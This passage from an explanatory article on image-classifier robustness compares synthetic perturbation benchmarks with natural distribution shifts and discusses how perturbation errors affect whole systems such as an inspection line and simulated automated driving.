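They calculated this figure for each model on ImageNetV2 and for the average over synthetic perturbations. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so robustness to the perturbations accounted for only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. For pixel attacks the correlation was −0.05. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

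Some individual perturbations, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all of them, but none was consistently good. Training models on brightness changes or Gaussian blur also gave them no substantial effective robustness on new datasets. Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always work. For example, a network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

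The 0.24 should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection method, so its photographs aren't especially blurred, dark or noisy, and there is little reason for a blur sweep to predict errors on them. Second, there was very little to predict, since the largest gain over expected accuracy that the researchers list for highly accurate models is 2.1 points. The result still counts against the common practice of treating a good average benchmark score over synthetic perturbations as evidence that a model will cope with new images of any kind.

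### Synthetic blur and real blur

A fairer test compares a synthetic perturbation with its natural counterpart. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) does this for blur, using 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers found the photographs by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry" (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021).

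Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photographs: larger models, self-attention (a network component that relates distant parts of an image), varied data augmentation and pretraining on more data. A network trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had the lowest error on the real blur. The researchers concluded that ImageNet-C can track robustness to real degradation.

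The evidence supports a narrower claim, since the photographs cover only blur. With 1,000 images, a model with 50% accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the set can confirm large improvements but can't reliably rank models with similar accuracy. The photographs also have no sharp versions for comparison, and nobody measured how blurred they are, so the experiment can't show, for instance, whether severity 3 of defocus blur causes as many errors as a real lens with the same amount of defocus.

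The same researchers found less agreement when the images differed in other ways. Varied augmentation also helped on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. It did not clearly help on SVSF, a set of storefront photographs that differ in camera, year and country.

Synthetic blur can also have the wrong shape. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) points out that ImageNet-C's motion blur uses only straight lines. Straight blur is realistic for the pump housings, which a conveyor belt carries in one direction, but a shaking hand usually moves a camera along a curve.

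### Why the published correlations disagree

Laugros and colleagues (2021) reported much higher correlations than Taori and colleagues. They took the 21 networks from their check of the six perturbation categories and measured how much accuracy each lost on synthetic perturbations and on five natural test sets. They compared ImageNet-C with the average result from 1,000 sets of 18 perturbations, three from each category.

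| Natural test set | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Average correlation with the balanced sets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| ObjectNet | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The balanced sets predicted better on average, mainly on the three test sets that differ most from ordinary photographs or that researchers chose for difficulty. Balance itself contributed to this. When the researchers took sets of 12 perturbations, two from each category, and swapped some so that a few categories dominated, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

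The ImageNetV2 correlations of 0.86 from Laugros and colleagues and 0.24 from Taori and colleagues measure different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, while Taori and colleagues first removed the part that clean accuracy explains. If more accurate networks tend to lose less on both perturbed images and ImageNetV2, the plain losses will correlate even if the sweep adds no information beyond clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues write that the networks they compared had similar clean accuracies, but their list includes a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, which differ by about 6 points in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results. The choice of networks could also account for some of the difference between the two correlations.

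The high correlation still helps someone who has only sweep results pick the best of several models. If they also know the clean accuracies, the sweep will probably add much less, at least for photographs without obvious degradation.

These studies are also five or six years old. They tested networks that predate current vision-language models, many of them trained only on ImageNet, so their correlations may not hold for models trained on blurred and noisy images. In a 2026 camera experiment, Wei and colleagues found more of the camera's failures when they chose risky photographs by results under synthetic perturbations than when they chose by the model's confidence on clean images. The gain was only nine percentage points, so the clean images provided most of the information, at least in that controlled setting with photographs of a screen.

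### Diagnosis and forecasting

The best argument for sweeps is that they isolate one change. In a blur sweep, the same photograph appears at every level and only the blur changes, so the tester can attribute a loss of accuracy at 3 pixels to the blur. Natural test sets don't allow this, because their images differ from the originals in viewpoint, background, lighting and much else. Testers also can't use them to find the blur level at which accuracy starts to fall unless someone has measured the blur in each photograph. Taori and colleagues, whose results are the main evidence against using synthetic scores to predict errors on real images, still call synthetic changes a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image.

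To forecast accuracy in use, the tester also has to know how common each condition is. With the shares in the 50/40/10 example, the forecast for model A is 84%. The forecast can still be wrong if the sweep leaves out a condition. Suppose a new design of housing makes up a fifth of production, and model A classifies only 60% of those correctly. Field accuracy is then 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 79%, so the forecast is almost 5 points too high even if the sweep measured the effect of blur exactly.

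A team with access to the camera can check the simulated part of the forecast. It could photograph 200 housings in focus and again with the focus ring slightly turned, then blur the sharp photographs by the same measured amount. Suppose the classifier gets 78% right with simulated blur and 71% with real blur, including 24 housings it gets right only in the simulated version and 10 only in the real one. The difference is 7 points, with a 95% margin of about 5.6. The simulation is then probably too mild, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points. Because both sets show the same housings, differences between parts can't explain the result, as they could with the Flickr photographs.

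### From image errors to system failures

A classifier is usually part of a larger system, and some of its errors have no consequences. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested perturbations both on single images and in simulated driving. On single images, they tested SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. For driving, they used DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. They trained it separately for two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and ran each perturbation at five strengths on ten roads, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator.

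| Perturbation | Average IoU (SegFormer) | Drives completed in Udacity (DAVE-2) | Drives completed in Donkey Car (DAVE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise damaged the pixel labels most but hardly affected the driving. With snow, the car left the road in 35 of the 50 Udacity drives, even though the pixel labels barely changed. Choosing perturbations for the driving test from the IoU column would have meant dropping snow, sharpening and contrast.

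The table shows that a perturbation's effect on one component is a poor guide to its effect on a different system. However, it can't show which of one network's image errors led to a crash, because the columns come from different networks that do different tasks. Neither network is an image classifier. Results also differ between the simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion, but the separately trained networks may also have contributed.

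Leonhard and colleagues give a general reason why tests on single images can miss such effects. In driving, each steering command changes the camera's next image, so errors can build up or cancel out. Suppose each frame's error moves the car sideways by 1 cm, and nothing corrects it. If the direction is random, the car will typically be about 10 cm off after 100 frames, or five seconds at 20 frames per second. If every error is in the same direction, it will be a metre off. The average error size is the same in both cases, so a sweep that reports only that average can't distinguish them.

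Counting completed drives can miss problems too. Under Gaussian noise, the car completed 86% of its Udacity drives, but in those drives its jitter, a measure of unsteady steering, rose from 2.8% to 44.8%. Stronger saturation in Donkey Car caused 27 failures, all because the car ran out of time rather than because it left the road. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging over the five strengths may hide effects at particular ones. Fog, for example, has an average IoU of 0.56, but its scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.67 depending on the strength.

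PerturbationDrive's newer simulator mode avoids this average. It starts with a weak perturbation and increases the strength until the car fails or the levels run out, so the result is the first strength that causes a failure. This corresponds to the blur width at which a classifier falls below its minimum. The mode takes fewer drives than testing every level, but it can't show whether the car would succeed again at a higher strength.

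Lambertenghi and colleagues also trained both networks further on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, and DAVE-2's success rate rose from 35% to 78% in snow. This suggests that common perturbations resemble weather in some way, but some of the gain may come from the additional data, since the extra training also used new scenes and roads and improved results in clear conditions. The tests also don't show whether the gains would hold in real weather.

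The effect of a classifier's errors on the system often depends on whether they repeat. Suppose the pump-housing line takes five photographs of each part and accepts the majority answer. If the classifier is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the same dirt on the camera window causes the same error in all five photographs, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Noise that changes from frame to frame is probably closer to the first case, and a constant blur to the second. The tester can measure the effect on the majority answer by perturbing all five photographs of each part, keeping the dirt or blur the same across them, and taking the vote before counting errors.
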